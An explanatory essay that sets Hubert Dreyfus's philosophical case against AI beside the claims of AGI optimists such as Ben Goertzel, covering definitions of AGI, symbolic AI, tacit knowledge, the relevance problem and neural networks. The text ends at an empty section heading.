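# Is Artificial General Intelligence Achievable? The Dispute between Hubert Dreyfus's Followers and AGI Optimists

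## What does it mean to ask whether AGI is achievable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can do. People argued about whether it could be built long before it had that name. In 1964 the Rand Corporation, then an important centre of AI research, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant. A year later Dreyfus submitted a report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which the leaders of Rand's AI project thought was nonsense. Dreyfus later expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing mainly that computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. Ragnar Fjelland (2020) recounts this history in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* and sides with Dreyfus, as other "Dreyfusian critics" do. AGI optimists disagree, including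 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and expects a machine to match people within a few years.

The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "AGI" and "achievable" mean. "AGI" has several definitions in current use, and "achievable" can mean anything from "allowed by the laws of physics" to "finished by 2029".

### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article, to describe systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 as a title for a book of Goertzel's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, gives this account. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*,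 remembers several of the book's contributors helping to choose the phrase. He also admits that the term has no agreed precise definition, but this doesn't bother him much, because biologists have no precise definition of life either and still study viruses.

The looseness does matter for the question of achievability, because the definitions set different bars. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine of them in *Position*. Legg and Goertzel had in mind a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers in its charter to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is much more demanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, and offers five sample tasks, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary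 kitchen.

Marcus's version includes cooking, so a system would need a robot body to pass. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition. The difference matters for Dreyfus's argument because "AGI needs a body" can mean either that AGI must include physical skill or that a system without a body will never acquire the mental skills. The first claim is true or false depending on how AGI is defined, but Dreyfus was making the second.

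Other researchers have tried to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring system, based on human intelligence testing, covers ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. Newer systems have overtaken both models, but such differences between abilities are worth remembering because a single word like "general" hides them.

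The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure of intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family that looks at task performance alone supported the claim. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private problems of Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another test in the series. Still, the verdict changed with the definition, which is a reason to be cautious about announcing one. OpenAI itself sent mixed signals at the launch. According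 to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more radically that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, so generality can't be defined by reference to people. Goertzel partly agrees, since no system with finite time and memory, people included, could be good at everything. But nobody in this dispute needs a system to be good at everything, because "general" here means roughly as broad as a person.

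The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system for one task or domain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing else. By Goertzel's test, a narrow system typically needs people to reprogram it when the task changes a little, whereas a person would adapt. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that breadth and level are separate dimensions, so a narrow system can still be strong: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

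Not everyone would accept the last part. In 2023 Goertzel classed language models as narrow AI whose scope is enormous because it covers much of what people have put on the internet. Fjelland goes further and insists that advances in narrow AI are not advances in AGI. If Fjelland is right, impressive results in narrow AI are not evidence of progress toward AGI, however many there are, and critics and optimists will interpret the same results in opposite ways.

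### Three ways to build a machine that thinks

**Symbolic AI** was the dominant approach when Dreyfus began to write. The programmer chooses symbols for things like *patient*, *fever* or *infection*, and writes explicit rules for combining them, such as "if the patient has a fever and a high white cell count, suspect an infection." The program matches its rules against the facts it has, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer or no more rules apply. Two founders of the field, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that manipulating symbols this way is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. One advantage of the approach is that anyone can trace how the program reached its answer. But someone has to state the knowledge first, and Dreyfus thought that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it without being able to spell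 it out.

A **neural network** learns from examples instead of being given the rules. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. To recognise a cat, the network takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to shapes, and the last layer produces the answer. At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the answer is a guess. A training procedure compares it with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Since nobody specifies what a cat looks like, it is hard to tell what the network has learned. Fjelland describes a system that separated huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy. Its makers later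 found that it was detecting snow, which lay on the ground in most of the wolf pictures.

A **large language model** (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts the weights so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting arbitrary text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can act as an agent and carry out tasks with many steps. GPT-6 Astra, for example, fills in online forms, tests software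 and books tennis courts. Developers usually freeze the weights once training ends, so anything the model learns while in use has to be kept in its input text or in a separate memory store.

### Four questions under one word

With the methods in view, "Is AGI achievable?" comes apart into four questions:

1. Could any machine at all be generally intelligent?
2. Could a digital computer be, by running a program?
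3. Could a given method get there, such as symbolic rules, or language models without much else?
4. Will it happen by a given date?

If no machine could ever achieve AGI, then no computer will, by any method, in any year. But the failure of one method is only weak evidence about what computers in general can do, and a missed deadline is even weaker evidence. Even a good argument from physics that AGI is possible doesn't establish whether to expect it this decade.

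Dreyfus gave very different answers to different versions of the question. *What Computers Can't Do* firmly denied that programs made of explicit rules could achieve AGI. Dreyfus was much less firm about whether any machine could, and agreed that simulating the brain is possible in theory. That left other routes partly open, though most AI laboratories were not pursuing one that needed something like a body and a childhood. The mathematician Roger Penrose argues that human thinking is not algorithmic, which counts against every digital computer, whatever its program, but not against every conceivable physical device.

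Fjelland argues that AGI is unachievable in principle because computers are not in the world. But the claim is conditional. Computers will never acquire human-like intelligence, on this view, *as long as* they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This leaves open whether a machine could ever meet that condition, and someone might accept everything Fjelland says about today's computers and still think one could.

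Goertzel says AGI is achievable in principle and on digital computers, but he doubts the currently favoured method. The 2023 paper argued that improving language models step by step is not a practical way to reach human-level AGI, though such models could be a significant part of a larger system. In a more recent interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel kept to that view and put human-level AGI at around 2029, give or take a few years. So an optimist about AGI can be sceptical about LLMs, which is easy to miss when people treat the two as one topic.

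Goertzel has predicted AGI too early before, in a talk from around 2007 called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Goertzel now argues, perhaps rightly, that humanity didn't really try. The missed forecast is a reason to be cautious about any one person's date, but it isn't evidence against the possibility of AGI. Surveys can also give inconsistent dates. In one that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave 2047 as the median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the full automation of labour even odds only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two sound like nearly the same event.

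Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and three colleagues argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. As Erika Johnson reports for the university, they require breadth and real competence across domains, but not perfection, mastery of everything, or a mind built like a human one. They say no individual person would pass a stricter test.

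### Human-like and human-level

The two camps most often talk past each other about human-likeness, the last item on Chen and colleagues' list of things they don't require. An intelligence is human-like if it works the way people's does, and human-level if it performs as well as people do. Fjelland writes that human-like AI is often called AGI, and concludes that computers will never have human-like intelligence. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, and say explicitly that it need not think or understand as people do. Burnell and colleagues, who propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties against a sample of adults, also look at what a system accomplishes rather than how. They expect machines to lack some human processes and to have others that no human has.

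The critics draw on the philosophical tradition of Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, which puts the body and practical activity first. In Heidegger's example, people have a concept of a hammer because they grow up in a culture where they handle such things. A program with no such history lacks that kind of understanding, even if it writes well about carpentry. The optimists care about what machines will be able to do, partly because capabilities change the world and partly because they are far easier to measure than understanding. Goertzel dislikes the phrase "human-level" and prefers "human-capable", because a machine that matched people at everything would be vastly better than they are at some things, as computers already are at long division.

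So far both camps could be right, because a machine could do as well as people at everything while working nothing like them. They conflict only if machines cannot reach human-level performance without working in something like the human way, a premise that Dreyfus and Fjelland both need. This premise is about performance, so results can count against it. When a system with no body or upbringing matches people at some task, the premise fails for that task. It might still hold for others, and Morris and colleagues themselves allow that acting in the physical world may turn out to be necessary for the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks.

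Neither side can infer one claim from the other without that premise. Evidence that a language model doesn't learn as a child does is not enough to show that it must fail at medicine or law, and a high score in either field doesn't make it a person. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats these inferences as opposite errors, and finds that current models have substantial functional understanding within bounded domains, but not the experiential understanding that people have.

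### Weak AI, strong AI and consciousness

The word "experiential" introduces a further distinction, which the philosopher John Searle drew in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). According to weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle rejected strong AI because he thought no program is sufficient by itself for thinking. He still held that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines and attributed their thinking to their causal powers.

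Later writers have broadened the terms. Fjelland uses "weak AI" for any attempt at machine intelligence that doesn't assume it is identical to human intelligence, so AGI can be weak AI. The label is confusing because a weak AI in this sense might outperform everyone alive. But it distinguishes competence from having a mind, whereas "intelligence" can mean either.

Consciousness, the presence of any subjective experience at all, belongs on the strong side of that line. Morris and colleagues leave it out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. Goertzel thinks it is worth debating whether a digital computer could be conscious, but treats that as a separate question from how intelligent machines can get. People often confuse the two questions in ordinary talk. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" are really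 asking whether the machine has a soul. Someone who fully accepts Searle's argument can still expect a computer to score 100% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, but without understanding any of the questions.

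## What did Hubert Dreyfus argue that computers could not do?

Hubert Dreyfus's argument, unlike Searle's, is about what computers can do. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do things that children and sometimes animals do, such as playing games, solving simple problems, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He set aside whether a robot could be conscious or fall in love. He thought philosophers had skipped the question about simpler tasks because the press and some AI researchers had led them to believe that machines could already do those tasks, or soon would.

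### The predictions of 1957

Much of that belief came from Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that the world now had machines "that think, that learn and that create", and predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would write music to which critics would grant "considerable aesthetic value";
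4. most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Simon had some grounds for confidence. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, he had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, found a difference between the current situation and the goal, then looked for an operation that would reduce it. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent phones and asks the shop to bring one. Such methods are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often shorten a search but don't guarantee an answer. Hubert Dreyfus and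 his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, later wrote that the rallying cry behind this work was that minds and digital computers are both physical symbol systems.

In 1965, two years before the deadline, Dreyfus reviewed the results so far. He found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, in which a dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulties. Work on pattern recognition had started late, without any easy successes, and had soon stalled too. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another program proved the schoolroom theorem about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, praised the proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but historians credit it to Pappus, around AD 300. In *What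 Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) added that five government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and that an official report of 1966 had concluded there was no prospect of a useful result. Newell had retired the General Problem Solver in 1967.

Dreyfus's opponents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were quick to point out that setbacks alone don't prove much. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus was judging all possible digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, and by papers that were mostly out of date. Papert also separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that computers are limited in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs could already do. Even if the field had stagnated,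 the cause might have been a lack of memory, money or good ideas, so Dreyfus needed a reason to think that the difficulties were permanent.

### Zeroing in

His reason was that people don't solve the problem that was defeating the programs. They avoid it.

In chess, the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each move. If a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. The programs of the time used heuristics to discard most of these, and sometimes discarded the best move. Simon believed that masters used better heuristics and that researchers could discover them by asking players to think aloud. Dreyfus examined one of the resulting transcripts, in which the player notices that an opposing rook is undefended and then works through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called working through the moves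 "counting out", and agreed that computers could do it. But the player could hardly have noticed the rook by checking everything, because Newell, Shaw and Simon's own evidence was that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move.

Dreyfus said that the player "zeroed in" on the rook. Cues from all over the board stayed on the *fringe of consciousness*, William James's term for what people are dimly aware of without attending to it, like a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. These cues made one part of the board look promising without the player ever considering them separately. Simon's side could reply that the player had been counting out unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why anyone with such a fast and accurate unconscious search would break it off and continue slowly and consciously.

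One possible answer to this question is that one process is good at suggesting moves and another at checking them, and both could still be computations. The transcript does show that conscious, step-by-step reasoning begins after something else has picked out what to reason about.

Dreyfus found a similar gap in problem solving. Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed a program that planned its proofs by ignoring inessential details. Before the programming began, they sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight. Another program doing the sorting would need its own way of telling the essential from the inessential, and so on without end, unless a person made the distinction.

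Translation depends on what Dreyfus called *ambiguity tolerance*, the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where it might mean a mile away. In a famous example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out except by a trick that would fail on the next example. Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed giving the computer some common-sense physics, including the sizes of things. Dreyfus answered that someone who whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film might well mean a fountain pen. So the listener has to grasp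 the situation before facts about size can help determine the meaning.

### The relevance problem

The general difficulty is how a system finds the few facts that matter among the countless facts that could. Dreyfus illustrated this with betting on a horse race. He imagined a program that knows each horse's age, jockey and past performance, and allowed that it might do better than the average handicapper. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or a jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race.

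If the program checks everything that could matter, it never places a bet, because there is no end to such facts and it has to examine each one even to find that it is irrelevant. A fixed list would solve that problem, but then the program loses whenever something off the list is decisive. It could pick extra facts at random, but only from a list that somebody had already drawn up. The programmer might instead write rules about relevance, such as "consider allergies if goldenrod is in flower near the track". But this rule matters to very few races, and the program has to find it among thousands of others, which is the original problem again. This difficulty is closely related to the frame problem of AI, which is how a program can tell what an action leaves unchanged without checking every fact it has.

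People don't seem to go through any of this. On Dreyfus's account, the goldenrod stays on the fringe of a bettor's awareness, and the bettor thinks of it at once when the horse sneezes.

Papert called this style of argument the "superhuman human fallacy" because it compares the machine with a person who never misses anything. Most bettors will never think of goldenrod, and all of them sometimes lose to someone better informed. Papert also noted that Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could search a long list only by checking the items one by one, when programmers had much faster methods.

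Papert was right that the example doesn't show that machines must fall short of people, since a machine that overlooks what people usually overlook is no worse than they are. But people get most ordinary cases right, and quickly, and a reply about exceptional cases doesn't explain how a program could do even that. Minsky admitted in the same year that it was hard to find any way of classifying knowledge that works for many different kinds of problem. The relevance problem was still a challenge to the programs of the 1960s after Papert's memo.

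### Four areas of intelligent behaviour

Dreyfus didn't say that computers could do nothing intelligent. He divided intelligent behaviour into four areas and made a different forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal: depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, everyday language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Out of reach |
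| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics | Programmable |
| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |

Dreyfus thought researchers went wrong by treating all these tasks as one continuum, so that success with checkers looked like a step toward conversation. He compared them to alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and spent centuries trying to get gold out of lead by the same methods. In the difficult areas, he thought, computers were best used to work with people. A chess player who picked out a promising position and let a machine work through the possible moves would be formidable.

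Papert tested the line Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess, which is the easiest part of the scheme to test. He took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The difference is large, but it is one of quantity, and faster computers shrink it. Checkers was also harder than Dreyfus supposed. He had written that a program could explore all the possibilities up to twenty moves deep. At seven moves per position, that would be about 80 quadrillion sequences, which no computer of the time could have managed. Arthur Samuel's good checkers program, which Dreyfus admired, used a simple method to get the results that people get by something that feels like intuition, which suggests that a chess program might do the same.

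In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beneath his remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

That is a fair defence of the one sentence, but Dreyfus also made broader claims. The 1965 report stated that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. In 1972 Dreyfus, who described himself as "a rank amateur", wrote that Greenblatt's program seemed to have reached saturation, as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. These claims proved wrong when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Simon was also badly wrong about the date, since the victory came thirty years after his deadline. Deep Blue won largely by counting out moves on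 a scale that no person could approach. Dreyfus may therefore have described human chess correctly without having good reason to think that a machine had to play the same way.

### Four assumptions behind the optimism

Dreyfus argued that AI researchers stayed confident through so many disappointments because of four assumptions. He thought they treated these as axioms, although each was only a hypothesis.

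The **biological assumption** is that the brain works, at some level, with the equivalent of on/off switches. It seemed natural because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus replied that the brain would be a digital computer only if each pulse stood for a definite step in its information processing. If the rate of firing carries the information instead, the brain is an analogue device, which represents information by continuously varying quantities, as a slide rule represents numbers by lengths. John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer, had leaned toward this view in 1956, and physiologists had since found signals between neurons that vary by degrees.

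Dreyfus was right about the neurons, but AI didn't depend on them. He himself accepted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate any analogue one. He doubted that simulating a brain was practical, because nobody knew the equations describing it and solving them might take impossibly long. He cited a calculation by H. J. Bremermann that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. This limit counts against searching through every possibility in a large problem. It is weaker evidence against simulating a brain, since the limit is enormous and applies to the brain too.

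The **psychological assumption** is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, as a program does. Newell and Simon had tested this by comparing a printout of the General Problem Solver's steps with what people said while solving logic problems. They reported that the program explained one person's behaviour completely, with "five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". In one, the person went back to correct an earlier move, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus said this was like Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He added that a process can fit a calculation without carrying it out, as planets stay in orbit without solving differential equations.

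This damaged a theory of human thinking. But an engineer can give up that theory and still hope to build a machine that matches human performance by other means. Dreyfus saw this, so his case against AI rests on the remaining two assumptions.

### Tacit knowledge

The **epistemological assumption** is that rules can describe all non-arbitrary behaviour, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it, whether or not people follow the rules themselves. The obvious difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words.

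Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the standard example of a bicycle rider. Riders who start to fall to one side steer toward that side, and the resulting curve brings them upright. In a simple model, a rider who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed *v* keeps balance on a curve of radius *r* when

*v*²/*r* = *g* tan θ,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The sharpness of the curve, 1/*r*, is therefore *g* tan θ / *v*². At twice the speed, the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

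Dreyfus used the example to distinguish between describing a skill and explaining it. The formula describes what a successful rider achieves, but it doesn't explain what happens in the rider's mind or brain. A robot could perhaps ride by calculating the formula, and Dreyfus did not object to using physics to guide a machine's movements. He doubted that such rules existed for behaviour whose point depends on the situation, and his test case was the use of language.

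The linguist Noam Chomsky had shown how formal rules could describe much of a speaker's competence, the ability to tell well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones. Those rules did not describe performance, the use of sentences on particular occasions. Suppose someone in a conversation about promising authors says, "The idea is in the pen." The others find this use of "in" odd but understand it. A programmer could add a rule for this case, but speakers could break that rule too and still expect their listeners to understand them.

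A supporter of AI could answer that this shows only that researchers haven't found all the rules yet. So Dreyfus added an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that doesn't depend on examples. To apply a rule, someone has to recognise that it fits the situation. If recognising this requires another rule, then applying that rule requires yet another, and the regress never ends. People escape the regress because at some point the right interpretation is obvious, given what they are trying to do. Dreyfus argued that a computer can't escape it this way, because it isn't trying to do anything and isn't in a situation. For a computer, the regress can stop only at data that mean the same in every context.

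### Is the world made of facts?

The **ontological assumption** is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts, each independent of the others. Dreyfus considered this the deepest of the four assumptions. Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited doubters to multiply by ten. Dreyfus objected to counting knowledge at all. To recognise a chair is to understand how it relates to tables, to tired people, to bodies that bend at the knee and to the custom of having furniture, and none of these is a self-contained fact either.

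John McCarthy, who then directed AI research at Stanford, had proposed a formal language for describing situations, with an expression for "I am at home". Dreyfus pointed out that people can be at home while in the backyard, and can stand inside a house they own without being at home because they haven't moved in yet. Being at home depends on ownership, habits and purposes, so a description of where someone's body is cannot capture it.

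This argument works well against programs that store what they know as explicit statements, but Dreyfus wanted a conclusion about digital computers in general. He reasoned that because a computer takes in discrete bits, whatever it knows must consist of discrete facts, but that doesn't follow. Papert came close to this point when he wrote that a letter in a formula can be a definite symbol and yet leave open which number it stands for. Similarly, a pixel in a photo of a cat has a definite brightness, but that number isn't a fact about cats. A system might hold what it knows in the overall pattern of many numbers, none of which represents a fact on its own.

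### The philosophers behind the argument

Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had inherited their assumptions from philosophy without noticing. Socrates demanded a rule for recognising every pious act. Hobbes claimed that reasoning is calculation, and Leibniz hoped for a notation in which people could settle any dispute by calculation. Wittgenstein gave the idea its purest form in an early book, the *Tractatus*, which describes the world as made up of independent atomic facts. He later criticised the book severely. Dreyfus saw the computer as the first real test of this tradition and drew his premises from the philosophers who had turned against it.

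Dreyfus took the idea of being-in-the-world from Martin Heidegger. On this view, people deal with things that already matter to what they are doing, and facts stand out only against that background. They don't first collect neutral facts and then give them significance. If this is right, the ontological assumption has the order backwards, because it starts from the facts and tries to construct the background out of them.

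Dreyfus drew his ideas about the body from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people's practised grip on their surroundings lets them respond to a whole scene without first analysing it into parts. Dreyfus needed something like this to explain how people could zero in without an unconscious search. In 1965 he mentioned Merleau-Ponty only in a footnote and declined to defend the idea there, but by 1972 he had given the body its own chapter. His best-known claim, about the body, was thus a later addition to an argument that began with chess and translation.

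Dreyfus took the regress of rules from Wittgenstein, along with an argument about how people learn to talk. If an adult points at a table and says "brown" to a child, the word might mean the colour, the shape, the size or the table itself. The child can tell which is meant only if they already share some of the adult's interests and activities, which Wittgenstein called a form of life.

Papert thought none of this could bear on engineering, because how thinking feels is poor evidence of how it works, even in people. The sky looks like an unbroken expanse of blue, although the retina detects it with separate cells. This is a strong reply to the claim that people respond to wholes and that no system of separate parts could. It is a weaker reply to the regress of rules, which would be a problem for any system that relied only on explicit rules, however its thinking felt.

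### The five stages of skill

In the 1980s symbolic AI became a business. Companies sold expert systems, programs made of rules that engineers had obtained by interviewing specialists such as doctors or geologists. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus responded in a book of 1986, *Mind over Machine*, with a model of how adults acquire a skill. They distinguished five stages, which learning to drive illustrates:

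1. The *novice* follows rules that take no account of context, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. The *advanced beginner* also goes by things that only experience can teach, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. The *competent* driver faces too many such details to attend to them all, and so picks a goal, such as saving time, and uses it to decide what matters.
4. The *proficient* driver sees without working it out that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do about it.
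5. The *expert* simply slows down.

On this model, people begin with rules and leave them behind as they improve. That would explain why specialists struggled to tell the engineers what they knew. When pressed for rules, they gave those they remembered from their training or made up new ones to fit what they did. The brothers concluded that a program made from such rules might become competent but would fall short of the experts who had supplied them.

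This is a persuasive explanation of why interviewing experts yields poor rules. It is less convincing as a forecast for machines, because it assumes that a program has to get its skill from what experts say. Deep Blue used speed to compensate for its lack of intuition. A program can also learn from examples, so that nobody has to put the expert's knowledge into words.

### Computers, or one way of programming them?

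Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Dreyfus found real weaknesses in programs that follow logical rules and do not learn, but wrongly attributed them to computers in general. They joke that his book would have had less impact if its title had named only that kind of program.

Dreyfus's own writing gives them some support. In 1972 he wrote that the brain might be a vast network of randomly connected neurons, and that a computer could simulate such a network. But he said the simulation would be "in no sense a heuristic program", and so would not support AI as Simon and Minsky understood it. Most of his arguments against rules therefore don't apply to neural networks, which he discussed in detail only later.

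Dreyfus did give learning some attention, though. In 1965 he agreed with Bar-Hillel that a good translation program would have to learn about the world. But he argued that learning wouldn't solve the problem, because a learner has to know what is essential in an experience to learn the right thing from it, as the child does with "brown". Russell and Norvig's objection doesn't refute that argument, which applies to any machine that learns from examples.

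Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. Researchers never managed to write down common sense as a list of facts and rules, and the relevance problem got worse as the lists grew, because each new fact was one more to search through. He was also right that success at a formal game is a poor guide to how soon a machine will cope with ordinary conversation, though nearly everyone in the field disagreed with him.

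His claims about digital computers in general have held up much less well, and chess is only one example. He endorsed Bar-Hillel's argument that no imaginable program could understand "The box was in the pen", which today's language models handle easily. In 1965 he expected that significant progress with everyday language would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Digital computers have since made that progress by running a different kind of program.

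## Did neural networks and robots meet Dreyfus's objections?

Dreyfus kept revising his views as neural networks developed, and his later writing is more conditional than his reputation suggests. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) wrote that nobody had proved even symbolic AI impossible. He called it a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for an approach that starts with impressive results in a narrow area and then keeps running into things it can't handle. Dreyfus had more hope for neural networks, at least at first. He compared himself to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who climbs out of a manhole holding a red flag just as a crowd of revolutionaries arrives.

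### Why networks escape the argument against rules

Neural networks are nearly as old as symbolic AI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns. He thought it would be easier to build a device that learns intelligent behaviour than to describe that behaviour in rules first. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections would have to be impractically large to do some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. Their proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but most researchers gave up on those too. In their 1988 article *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that nobody had ever refuted Rosenblatt's approach. By then a group around David Rumelhart and James McClelland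 had revived it with backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each connection contributed to it.

The revival of neural networks helped the Dreyfus brothers answer one of Newell and Simon's arguments for symbolic AI, that nobody had a specific rival theory of how intelligence works. In 1986 the brothers had suggested that the brain might match situations against stored holograms, but Hubert Dreyfus later admitted that this was unconvincing because no one had found anything like a hologram in the brain.

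Neural networks were a better answer. A trained network recognises a new chair because it resembles earlier ones in ways that nobody had to list. The regress of rules doesn't start, because the program never looks up a rule about chairs and decides whether it applies. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Dreyfus concluded that a computer running such a network is not a physical symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense.

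A defender of the older view could reply that the network has discovered the rules and stores them in its inner layers. Geoffrey Hinton found mixed evidence for this in a network he had trained on family relationships. Some of its inner units roughly tracked a person's generation or nationality, but most tracked nothing that anyone could name. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers argued that such units could not amount to a theory of the subject, because one more training example might change what they responded to. Hubert Dreyfus withdrew this argument in 1992. He wrote that it begged the question, since a network that had found the true theory would not have needed further correction.

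He relied instead on NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting weights. It learned to pronounce the text well, but they found no consistent set of features in its inner units across runs. A single small network is weak evidence for a general claim about skill, and Dreyfus said only that the research so far suggested it. Who was right hardly matters for the prospects of AI, because even if a network develops something like rules, nobody has to write them down beforehand, which is the task Dreyfus had thought hopeless.

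### Which pattern did the network learn?

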